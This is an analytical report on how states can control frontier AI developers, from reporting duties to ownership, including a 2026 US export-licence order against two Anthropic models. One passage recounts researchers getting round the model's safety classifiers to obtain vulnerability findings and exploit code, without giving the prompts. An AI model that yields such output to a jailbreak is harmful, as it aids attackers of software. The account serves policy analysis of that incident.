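# Degrees of state control over frontier AI developers, from regulation to ownership

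## What there is to control in a frontier AI company

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. State control over such a company can range from a law requiring it to file reports to outright ownership. Intermediate forms include licences, inspectors, military contracts, shares with veto rights, forced mergers and temporary takeovers. Governments developed most of these methods for banks, railways, steelmakers and arms manufacturers, long before language models existed. How much control each method gives a state over an AI company depends on what the company has and which decisions it makes.

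### Which companies count

"Frontier AI" has no single agreed definition, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) identifies three in use. The relative definition, adopted in the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, covers models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A narrower one also requires that the model be capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Governments that write statutes tend to define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

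California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, including any later fine-tuning, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A frontier developer is whoever "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a hospital that only uses one doesn't qualify. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law mostly requires disclosure: a written governance framework and reports of safety incidents.

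A numerical compute threshold goes out of date. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold ten times lower. The relative definition avoids this problem but leaves borderline cases unclear.

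Under the relative definition, three American developers make up the frontier in December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. Among Chinese developers, Moonshot scored 46 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek and Zhipu each scored 32. Meta and Amazon also train large models, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alongside the leading three when it discusses which companies Washington might take over.

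This list is short, which *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues makes frontier development fairly legible to the law without a massive increase in state capacity. Nearly every developer on it is subject to the US or Chinese government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes frontier AI as a strategic asset that the home state controls and other states depend on. The Kenyan or Italian government can set rules for what a developer sells in its country, but the developer's staff and most of its machines are beyond its reach. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone firms, whereas Google's AI work is part of a much larger business, so a state that wanted only the AI work would have to separate it from the rest first.

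### What such a company has

The most distinctive asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Copying the weights is easy and leaves the original in place, so controlling them means controlling who has copies. Some developers deliberately give up this control. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and lists Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba among the developers that release them. No state can recall weights once they have been released this way. The main Claude and GPT models stay on servers, and customers send requests to them over the internet. Anthropic or OpenAI can therefore cut off a customer at any time, and so can a government with power over either company.

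Weights also lose their value quickly. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how much earlier a closed model had reached the same score as the best open one. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. These figures may understate the gap. Developers could have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, and Artificial Analysis's revised index of October put Kimi 12 points behind the leader, compared with 3 in the previous version. Even so, if a state seized only one set of weights, a free model of similar ability would probably be available within a year, so the capacity to make new models has more lasting value.

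Frontier AI developers need computing capacity, and they rent a good deal of it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) uses Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public to put its commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the customers whose payments are meant to cover this can leave at any time. A government that took over Anthropic would thus acquire its computing contracts and the obligation to pay for them, while many of the machines would stay with the cloud companies. The Cairo Review suggests that control over releases may end up shared among developers, cloud providers and governments, which seems right for any developer that does not own its data centres.

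Unpublished methods are harder to see and perhaps worth more. If McCandlish is right that algorithms drove much of the recent progress, then the leaders owe a large part of their advantage to knowing how to train models. The companies guard this knowledge closely. The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share even the curve that shows how well successive models predict text, though the paper includes Anthropic's own.

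Some of that knowledge is in code and documents, and the rest is in the heads of the staff, who can resign. The Cairo Review argues that in China, where the state has far more power over private firms, a nationalized laboratory could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers if it lost its best researchers or was slowed by its reporting lines. No government has yet tested this forecast on a frontier developer, but it is one reason a state might decide against a takeover that it has the legal power to carry out.

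The last thing to control is money. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, had $131 billion of it on hand, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company in that position can turn down a government's investment and the conditions attached to it. It is less clear whether it could still do so after a bad year, given the $800 billion.

### What it decides

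A state that wants control over a developer usually wants a say in particular decisions. There are seven that matter most:

- What to train, on what data, and with how much of the available computing capacity. Outsiders see very little of this, though Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing capacity as one of three things developers should make public.
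- When to release a model, or whether to release it at all. The final say on this, and on who gets access, is release authority.
- Whom to serve. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, and withheld it from everyone else.
- Which uses to allow. Anthropic's two refusals to the military were mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.
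- How to secure the weights: which employees can reach them, and what stands in the way of a thief or a foreign intelligence service.
- Who leads the company. At Anthropic a special class of share lets the founders largely run things, on Mowshowitz's reading, and together with the employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance.
- Where profits go: to shareholders, into more computing capacity, or to the public.

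A state can take over one of these decisions and leave the other six to the company. The Cairo Review argues that the main contest is now over release, and the American disputes of 2026 support that view. But developers use their own models for research before anyone outside has access, and Anthropic writes that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A government that can only block a public launch has no control over that work or over what the company trains next.

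### Regulation, control, ownership and nationalization

Regulation means binding rules that a state imposes from outside. The rules usually apply to every company of a given kind, and each company keeps the decisions they do not cover. Control is the ability to determine a company's decisions, whether or not one owns it. Ownership means holding the company's shares or assets, which brings a right to the profits and to every decision not assigned to someone else. In economics, the residual control right is the right to decide whatever no law or contract has settled in advance. It is especially important in AI because people drafting a contract this year can hardly list everything that next year's model will be able to do.

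Nationalization, in the strict sense, is the transfer of a company's full ownership and control to the state, but many writers use the word more loosely. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes the idea in any form, calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalization. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses a broader definition that includes subsidies, export controls and dependence on government purchasing, and so concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun, though by that definition it has begun almost everywhere. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the phrase for gradual American control over AI laboratories, as opposed to the sudden takeover that earlier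 writers had imagined. These writers disagree more about what counts as nationalization than about the facts.

Ownership of an AI company and control over it can be entirely separate. Kalash recommends that any public stake in an AI company sit in a separate fund, with its voting rights capped or suspended and preferably no seat on the board. If the United States took the 5 percent stake in OpenAI that the company has reportedly discussed on those terms, with no votes or board seat, the stake would give the government a share of the profits but no power over the company's decisions. In 2026, the US government owned no shares in Anthropic but still brought about a temporary restriction on access to the company's Fable 5 model.

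The forms of control run in roughly this order:

- Reporting, licensing and withholding orders: the state demands information, makes a release depend on its permission, or tells a company to hold a particular model back.
- Inspectors, security rules and secrecy: officials or approved outsiders work inside the company, and the state lays down who may see the weights and what the staff may publish.
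- Government contracts and compelled orders: the state buys so much that it can set terms, or uses emergency law to make the company serve it first.
- Equity stakes and golden shares: the state holds ordinary shares, or a special share, often of no economic value, that carries a veto over named decisions.
- Arranged or forced mergers: the state pushes several developers into one, or steers a developer towards a buyer it approves of.
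- Temporary takeover: a public body runs the company for a time, in some versions (conservatorship is one) while the shareholders keep their title.
- Permanent takeover: the state acquires the company and keeps it.

These degrees of control are only loosely ordered by severity. A government directive to withhold a flagship model could cost a developer far more than selling a tenth of its shares to a passive public fund.

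Until 2025, state control of AI developers was mainly a subject for safety researchers, scenario writers and classified policy discussions. Then California passed SB 53, and the Trump administration began taking stakes or golden shares in companies, including Intel and U.S. Steel. The R Street Institute counted about a dozen within a year. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over military uses. The dispute was followed by Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos from the general public, a June executive order on early government access to new models, and the Fable 5 restriction. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies. By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating 5 percent (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government...*). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir,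 said in June that he had spent six months warning other technology chiefs that "we're going to be nationalized" (Fortune, 2026). The Cairo Review attributes much of the pressure to the developers themselves, because a company that declares its own model too dangerous for general release has already accepted the main premise of the case for state control.

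## How to tell how much control a state has over a firm

### The statisticians' test

National statisticians have to decide which companies belong to the public sector, because this determines whose accounts a company's output and debts go into. They follow the System of National Accounts, a United Nations manual for measuring economies, or in the European Union a version of it called the European System of Accounts. Both contain a test for government control, which a company can meet even if the state owns none of its shares.

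*Institutional units and sectors, economic territory and residence*, a manual chapter from the UN Statistics Division, defines control as "the ability to determine the general corporate policy of the corporation", meaning its key financial and operating policies. A government can have that ability without running the company from day to day or making its technical judgements. The chapter gives the example of a corporation that certifies aircraft as airworthy. The government may set the criteria, but the corporation judges whether each aircraft meets them. Similarly, a state might set the level of danger above which no AI model may be sold, and leave the testing to the developer's engineers.

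Under the manual, a private investor who holds more than half the votes controls the firm. Governments have other means of control, so statisticians look at eight indicators. The European Commission's *The Government Accounts* has a similar list, with some differences in wording.

| Indicator | UN manual | European version |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the votes | Normally enough, if each share has one vote | Normally enough, on the same condition |
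| Board | Power to appoint or remove a majority is likely to be enough; a veto over candidates can count | Power to appoint, remove, approve or veto a majority is enough |
| Key personnel | Power over the top executives may be decisive if control of the board is weak | Matters more if the top executives effectively set policy |
| Key committees | A public-sector majority could be enough, if the committees set key policies | Power over a majority of seats is decisive, on the same condition |
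| Golden shares and options | Not enough in themselves; it depends on the powers and when they apply | Not enough in themselves; reserve powers count only if they influence present policy |
| Regulation | Could be control if it effectively dictates how the company does business | Is control if it effectively dictates general policy |
| Dominant customer | Implies control if state influence keeps the company from serving anyone else | Other customers, even potential ones, are evidence against control |
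| Borrowing | Unusually strict conditions, or a state that is the only willing lender, may indicate control | Unusually strict conditions, or a need for state permission to borrow, indicate control |

A majority of the votes, or power over most of the board, is usually enough to establish control. The other indicators depend much more on the details. The European list ends with a catch-all for powers written into a company's constitution, such as approving its budget, and for public funding with conditions strict enough to dictate policy. When no single indicator is decisive, several weaker ones can together establish control. The United Nations' *General government and the public sector*, another chapter of the manual, says this decision is a matter of judgement and that statisticians need only treat similar cases alike.

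To work out whether a state holds a majority of the votes in a firm, statisticians add together the shares of every public body, so a ministry with 35 percent and a state pension fund with 20 percent have a majority between them. If shares carry unequal votes, statisticians count the votes rather than the shares. A state could therefore buy most of a developer's ordinary shares and still fail this part of the test, if another class of share carried most of the votes. At a company with thousands of small shareholders who seldom vote, a holder of well under half the shares may have control, but the UN manual says that no fixed minimum below 50 percent can guarantee it.

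Laws that apply to a whole class of companies or an industry do not count as control. By this standard, California's SB 53 gives the state no control over Anthropic or OpenAI, since it binds every large frontier developer in the same way. An order addressed to one company can count as control, but only if it determines the company's general policy. The restriction on access to Fable 5 covered one model for a limited time, so a statistician would almost certainly still have classified Anthropic as a private company.

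The exclusion for class-wide rules suits frontier AI less well than an industry with many firms, such as restaurants. Only three American developers are at the frontier, so a legislature could easily write a "class-wide" rule with one of them in mind. The manual also treats a company's choice to enter or stay in a heavily regulated industry as a sign that the state does not control it. That is reasonable for an investor deciding whether to build a power station, but less convincing for an AI developer that signed long computing contracts before the rules existed and has no other business to move into.

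Under the customer indicator, the UN Statistics Division treats a company as independent if it can decide for itself whether to deal with the state. Having even a minority of private customers usually indicates independence. Anthropic, which had private customers and refused the military two uses of its models, would easily count as independent. A developer whose contract barred it from selling to anyone but the defence ministry might not.

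A state can gain a great deal of power over a firm by lending to it, even before it owns any shares. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng 2015) recounts how the Obama administration forced out Rick Wagoner, the chief executive of General Motors, in March 2009 by threatening to withhold more bailout money. The government didn't acquire its 60 percent stake in the company until that June, so dating state control from share ownership would put its start about three months too late.

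The 2025 revision of the manual keeps the eight indicators of the 2008 edition. After a public consultation on the draft chapter, the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposed no changes to the paragraphs on control. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted the revision without a vote in June 2025, and the IMF expects only editorial amendments to the current version before it is final.

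This test suits people who have to sort every company into one of two categories. It is less useful for comparing degrees of control, since a developer that needs permission for every release and one that only files reports could both be classified as private.

### Two other definitions

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, uses a broader definition. Its regulations define control as the power to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a business, "whether or not exercised". That power can come from a majority of the votes, but also from a dominant minority holding, seats on the board, a special share, a contract or an informal arrangement to act together.

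The regulations also list examples of important matters. Several of them would be central to an AI developer:

- selling its main assets, including intangible ones
- closing or moving research facilities
- making major investments or entering new lines of business
- signing or ending significant contracts
- setting the rules for confidential technical information
- appointing senior managers, or staff with access to sensitive technology.

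Under this definition, a minority investor's veto over the sale of the entire business does not amount to control on its own, nor does a stake of 10 percent or less held purely as a passive investment. The committee applies the definition to foreign buyers, including foreign governments, but it could also be used to judge whether a company's own government controls it.

The American and European definitions differ most over powers that nobody has used yet. Suppose that in January a state obtains a golden share that lets it appoint most of a developer's board if one of the developer's models fails a government safety test. A model fails in June, and the state replaces the board in September. On the American definition the state probably has control from January. Under the UN manual it has control from June, when the circumstances in which it may act come about. European statisticians would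 probably wait until September, unless they had evidence that the power was already influencing the company's policy. (The UN manual adds that a company's status should generally reflect normal conditions, so a power that only a war would activate does not usually count.)

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), define ownership of an asset as having the residual control right over it. On their account, a buyer who takes over a supplier is paying for the power to decide matters that neither of them foresaw.

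The theory explains why it matters who has the right to decide, even if the two sides can always bargain later. Suppose a developer can spend $60 million on a training method that would make its next model worth $100 million more. If the developer has the right to decide how the model is used, it keeps the whole gain and comes out $40 million ahead, so it invests. Now suppose the state has that right, and the two sides can't agree in advance on how to share the gain. The developer then has to negotiate after it has spent the $60 million, when the state can block any use of the model. If they split the $100 million evenly, the developer receives $50 million and loses $10 million overall. Because the developer expects this, it doesn't invest, and the $40 million net gain is lost.

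A state also has reason to invest too little if it needs a developer's goodwill to use a secure data centre it has paid for. Giving one side the residual right strengthens that side's incentive to invest and weakens the other's, so Grossman and Hart conclude that the right should go to the side whose investment matters more to the joint result. For frontier AI, that is presumably the developer in most cases, as long as its unpublished methods and its staff are what produce new models. But their economic model leaves out harm to third parties, which is the usual reason for wanting a state to have the last word on a dangerous system. It can show how much investment would be lost by transferring control, but it is little help in judging whether the added safety would justify that loss.

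A useful question about any arrangement between a state and a developer is who decides matters that the documents don't cover. A contract might give a ministry detailed rights over forty listed uses of a model. If the model turns out to have a use that isn't listed, such as finding flaws in the software that runs power grids, the developer still decides what to do with it.

### When shareholdings mislead

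Each of these definitions treats shares as one source of control among several. Milhaupt and Zheng argue that the Chinese state has less control over the companies it owns, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

They present evidence that the state behaves very little like an owner of state-owned companies. It collects few or no dividends, and it often fails to get major operational and policy decisions carried out. The way these companies pay their executives suggests that it also has limited control over managers. The influence it does have comes mainly from its role as a regulator, which it also has over private companies. For private companies, they point to entrepreneurs' political connections, government support, and state control exercised outside the law.

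Labels such as "state-owned" and "private" are also unreliable. "Non-state" companies raised their share of China's industrial output from 22 percent in 1978 to 42 percent in 1993, but many of these were "collectively owned". Although they nominally belonged to all the residents of a community, no resident had the rights of an owner. Milhaupt and Zheng note that the preparations for Alibaba's 2014 share sale in New York showed how hard it can be to tell a state-owned company from a private one with powerful backers. They write that large Chinese companies of both kinds can either stay close to the state and show that they can deliver what the party wants, or seek independence and risk being marginalized.

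The article's argument is limited to relations between companies and the state in China, although it notes that states everywhere have some control over private companies through taxes, regulation and subsidies. It doesn't claim that ownership is irrelevant, or that private and state-owned companies are alike in every respect. The article dates from 2015, before China had made much use of special management shares, which are small state holdings that carry rights inside private companies.

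Some of the evidence can also be interpreted differently. A state that takes no dividends may be unable to collect them, or it may prefer that its companies reinvest the money, which would be a sign of control. And since the argument is about large, successful companies, we can't use it to judge how much control the state has over companies that stayed small because they avoided ties to it. The claim about private companies seems to me more secure, because examples of control without ownership are enough to support it. Supporting the claim about state-owned companies requires evidence that the state wanted something and failed to get it. A list of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's shareholders would be a poor guide to how far the Chinese state could influence a model release.

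### A grid of decisions and rights

If shareholdings mislead and a yes-or-no test is too coarse, one can ask instead what the state may do about each decision separately. The grid below is this report's own device, and no statistical office or regulator uses it. Its rows are the seven decisions from the previous section. Its columns are the rights a state might have over each of them, from weakest to strongest:

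- **None:** the state has no right at all.
- **Be informed:** the company must tell the state what it has decided.
- **Inspect:** officials may look for themselves.
- **Veto:** the state may block a choice but can't impose another.
- **Direct:** the state may order a particular choice, which the company's staff then carry out.
- **Operate:** the state's own people make the decision and carry it out.

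Alder and Birch are two invented developers. A public fund owns 10 percent of Alder but has given up its votes. Like any shareholder, it receives the accounts and hears about changes to the board. The state owns no part of Birch, but the defence ministry is its only customer. Their contract lets the ministry specify what Birch trains and what the models may do, block model releases and new customers, and inspect how Birch protects the weights. The contract doesn't cover Birch's leadership or profits, and Birch, as a private company, doesn't disclose information about either.

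| Decision | None | Be informed | Inspect | Veto | Direct | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to train | Alder | | | | Birch | |
| When to release | Alder | | | Birch | | |
| Whom to serve | Alder | | | Birch | | |
| Which uses to allow | Alder | | | | Birch | |
| How to secure the weights | Alder | | Birch | | | |
| Who leads the company | Birch | Alder | | | | |
| Where profits go | Birch | Alder | | | | |

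The state clearly has more control over one company than another if its right is at least as strong in every row and stronger in at least one. By that rule, neither Alder nor Birch ranks above the other, because the state has stronger rights over Birch in five rows and over Alder in two. The rule gives a partial order, meaning that some pairs of companies can't be ranked, whereas the familiar "spectrum" from light regulation to full nationalization implies that every pair can be.

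Most people would still say that Birch is under far more state control, and that is reasonable. If the columns are scored from 0 for no right to 5 for operating, Birch gets 16 points and Alder gets 2. But these totals depend on how the columns are spaced and how much weight each row gets, and the grid doesn't settle either. The step from inspection to veto, for example, may not be the same size as the step from veto to direction. With the columns scored this way, Alder would come out ahead only if leadership and profits each counted for more than eight times as much as each of the other decisions. A finance minister who cared only about revenue might weigh them that way, but a general would not.

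Small changes can also alter the ranking. If the ministry obtained a veto over Birch's chief executive and the right to see its accounts, the state's rights over Birch would be at least as strong as its rights over Alder in every row, and Birch would rank above Alder whatever the weights. Some comparisons are easy. Adding a right while taking none away always moves a company up, a company over which the state has no rights is at the bottom, and one that the state operates in all seven respects is at the top. Most real cases fall in between, where a single ranking breaks down. The non-voting 5 percent stake in OpenAI that the company has reportedly discussed would put a mark in the row for profits. The restriction on Fable 5 put one in the row for whom to serve. Ranking either above the other requires a judgment about which decision matters more.

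The three definitions also disagree about Birch, though none gives the state control over Alder. Under the American definition, the ministry probably controls Birch because a contract lets it decide important matters. Under the statisticians' definition, Birch may count as a public corporation, even though the state owns no shares in it, if the contract really prevents it from finding other customers. Grossman and Hart define control as the right to decide what the contract leaves open, and Birch's private owners still have that right.

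The grid includes rules that apply to a whole class of firms, which the statisticians' test leaves out. SB 53, for example, gives California a right to be informed about safety incidents at every large frontier developer, which is a real but weak right over each company. If the grid left out such rules, a heavily regulated industry would look the same as an unregulated one.

### What the grid leaves out

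A veto that officials use every month and a veto that nobody has ever used go in the same cell. The unused veto may have no effect, or it may be so effective that managers never propose anything the state would block. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because they rarely know what the company considered and dropped. The European rule that reserve powers count only when they influence present policy is hard to apply for the same reason. The state could also quickly obtain powers it does not yet have. A government with a majority in the legislature can add to its rights over Alder within weeks, and Alder's managers know it.

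The grid also omits informal pressure. The Obama administration had no legal right to choose General Motors' chief executive in March 2009, so a grid filled in that month would have shown "none" in the row for leadership, but Wagoner still lost his job. An official who also awards contracts or approves mergers can get a lot from a developer just by asking. An analyst could tentatively add such cases to the grid, given evidence of what the official asked for and what the company would otherwise have done. Without that evidence, the analyst could easily mistake a company's agreement with the government for obedience.

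Companies can also influence the state. Milhaupt and Zheng think this influence, which they call capture, explains Chinese state capitalism better than ownership does. They use the term broadly, for everything from bribing officials to alliances in which a company's fortunes and the government's goals become hard to separate. This complicates their own evidence, because a founder with close ties to the party may be taking instructions from it or helping to write them.

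Birch's contract could work like this too. It gives the ministry strong rights, and the ministry's ultimate threat is to cancel. If no other developer can supply a comparable model, cancelling would hurt the ministry at least as much as it would hurt Birch, and Birch can ask for more money or looser terms at each renewal. The same row of marks would indicate much more control if the ministry had three suppliers to choose from.

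## Reporting, licensing and orders to withhold a model

A government can use four powers to influence which AI models reach the public. It can require developers to tell it about a model, it can test the model before release, it can make release depend on its approval, and it can stop a model that is already on sale. In the grid of decisions and rights, reporting falls under "be informed" and testing under "inspect", while approving and stopping are both vetoes. The United States has tried or proposed all four since 2023.

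### Duties to report

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report its training plans, its protections for the model's weights and the results of its adversarial safety tests to the Commerce Department. Because the threshold was a fixed number, a company had little basis for an appeal. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law better known for making manufacturers fill military orders first. The reporting duty did not give the department power to refuse or delay a release because of what it learned.

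President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. If he had kept it, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would still have fallen below its threshold, judging by McCandlish's account of their training. The order did allow Commerce to lower the threshold, which could have brought more of them under it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce any risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. A developer can argue that a model is less dangerous than its size implies, and can challenge the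 Commission in the EU's courts.

The Commission learns about models, but developers do not need its permission to release them. It may later ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and under the act's timetable it has been able since August 2026 to fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus on frontier regulation built around safety frameworks that developers write, publish and implement. California's SB 53 takes this approach. Such laws are cheap to administer and hard to abuse, but officials mostly learn what the developer chose to measure.

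### Voluntary testing

Testing lets officials assess models themselves. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on "promoting advanced artificial intelligence innovation and security", which set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to new models. The order also disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in the AI newsletter Transformer. Federal agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' cybersecurity capabilities.

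Under this arrangement, the developer decides whether to submit a model for testing and whether to release it afterwards. The tests have no pass mark, so they produce no failing result that a developer could appeal.

Because a voluntary review has no pass mark, it also gives the developer no promise that the government will leave the model alone. The American and British governments both reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, and three days after the release the government acted against it. CEPA, another Washington think tank, criticizes that action and describes the model as "reviewed and cleared", but a voluntary review cannot clear a model. Anthropic learned something about its own safeguards and perhaps earned some goodwill.

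### Approval before release

Licensing would replace the voluntary review with a binding government decision. OpenAI publicly advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the first AI safety summit in 2023. The idea then lost favour in Washington, but it returned in the second half of 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would have given the government power to block models, imposed a duty of care on developers and overridden state AI laws.

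The most serious proposals as of 4 December 2026 were three bills, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Both the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, rely on independent organizations to verify models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

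The main difference is that if the regulator does nothing, a developer under MONITOR has to keep waiting to release a finished model, while under FRONTIER it can presumably go ahead. When open-weight models follow as closely as Raschka found, a developer that waited three months for approval might come to market alongside a free model of about the same ability. A MONITOR regulator could therefore do a company serious harm by asking for more tests, even if it never refused approval.

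A developer refused a license could normally challenge the refusal in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how American agencies make decisions, unless Congress wrote the licensing act to prevent that. How much the court could do would depend on the standard in the licensing act. If the act named a measurable danger, a judge could ask whether the regulator had measured it.

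FRONTIER's supporters want to leave much of that work to the verifiers. In a Capitol Releases press statement on the original bill, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that AI moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Such a market could adapt faster than a ministry, but it could also reward leniency if developers were free to choose and pay their own verifiers.

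According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of FRONTIER on 23 July with four cosponsors, having taken it from a 269-page discussion draft that was seven weeks old. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration stopped a model while Congress was still drafting legislation. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for defensive security work with about 200 member firms. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look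 like hacking.

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing, then found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of this. Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release but failed, according to an official quoted by Axios.

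On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "until further notice" it needed an individual licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

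The order still allowed Americans in the United States to use Fable 5, but not foreign persons there, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as a Canadian engineer in Seattle on a work visa. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, the order took effect at once, and a reply to the wrong person might have been a crime. Within hours the company switched both models off for everyone. An order to block connections from particular countries would have been much easier to obey, because a company can roughly tell where its users are but not their nationality.

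The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

#### The security case

The government never published its evidence. The fullest version of its argument comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarizes. According to Sacks, a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a user could bypass Fable 5's guardrails and get something like a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

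There is a serious argument for letting the government act without a public rulemaking. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept users from accessing them. If someone had found a way to remove those safeguards entirely, the government could hardly have spent months on a rulemaking while the method spread online.

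The two sides disagreed about whether Amazon's researchers had found anything of that kind. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration of the exploit.

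Those results come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government published no evidence against them. On the public evidence, the danger from this bypass looks small. Officials may have known more, or may have judged that a model with one weakness in its safeguards probably had others.

#### Two weeks of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Three days later four members of the House of Representatives, including Obernolte, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether it had measured other companies' models against the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who in the administration would decide.

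On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, exempting Anthropic's own foreign staff, as well as a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. For a few days, the Commerce Secretary was therefore vetting the model's customers by name. Fable 5 stayed under restriction. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

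That same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a preview for government-approved partners. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the administration requested this limit. OpenAI described it as a short-term step while it and the government worked out a repeatable process for future releases.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also announced four commitments:

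- to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests
- to investigate significant bypasses quickly and notify officials
- to set up teams for joint research on government priorities, and to provide a significant amount of computing for government testing and research
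- to work with the government and other developers towards a common, voluntary security standard.

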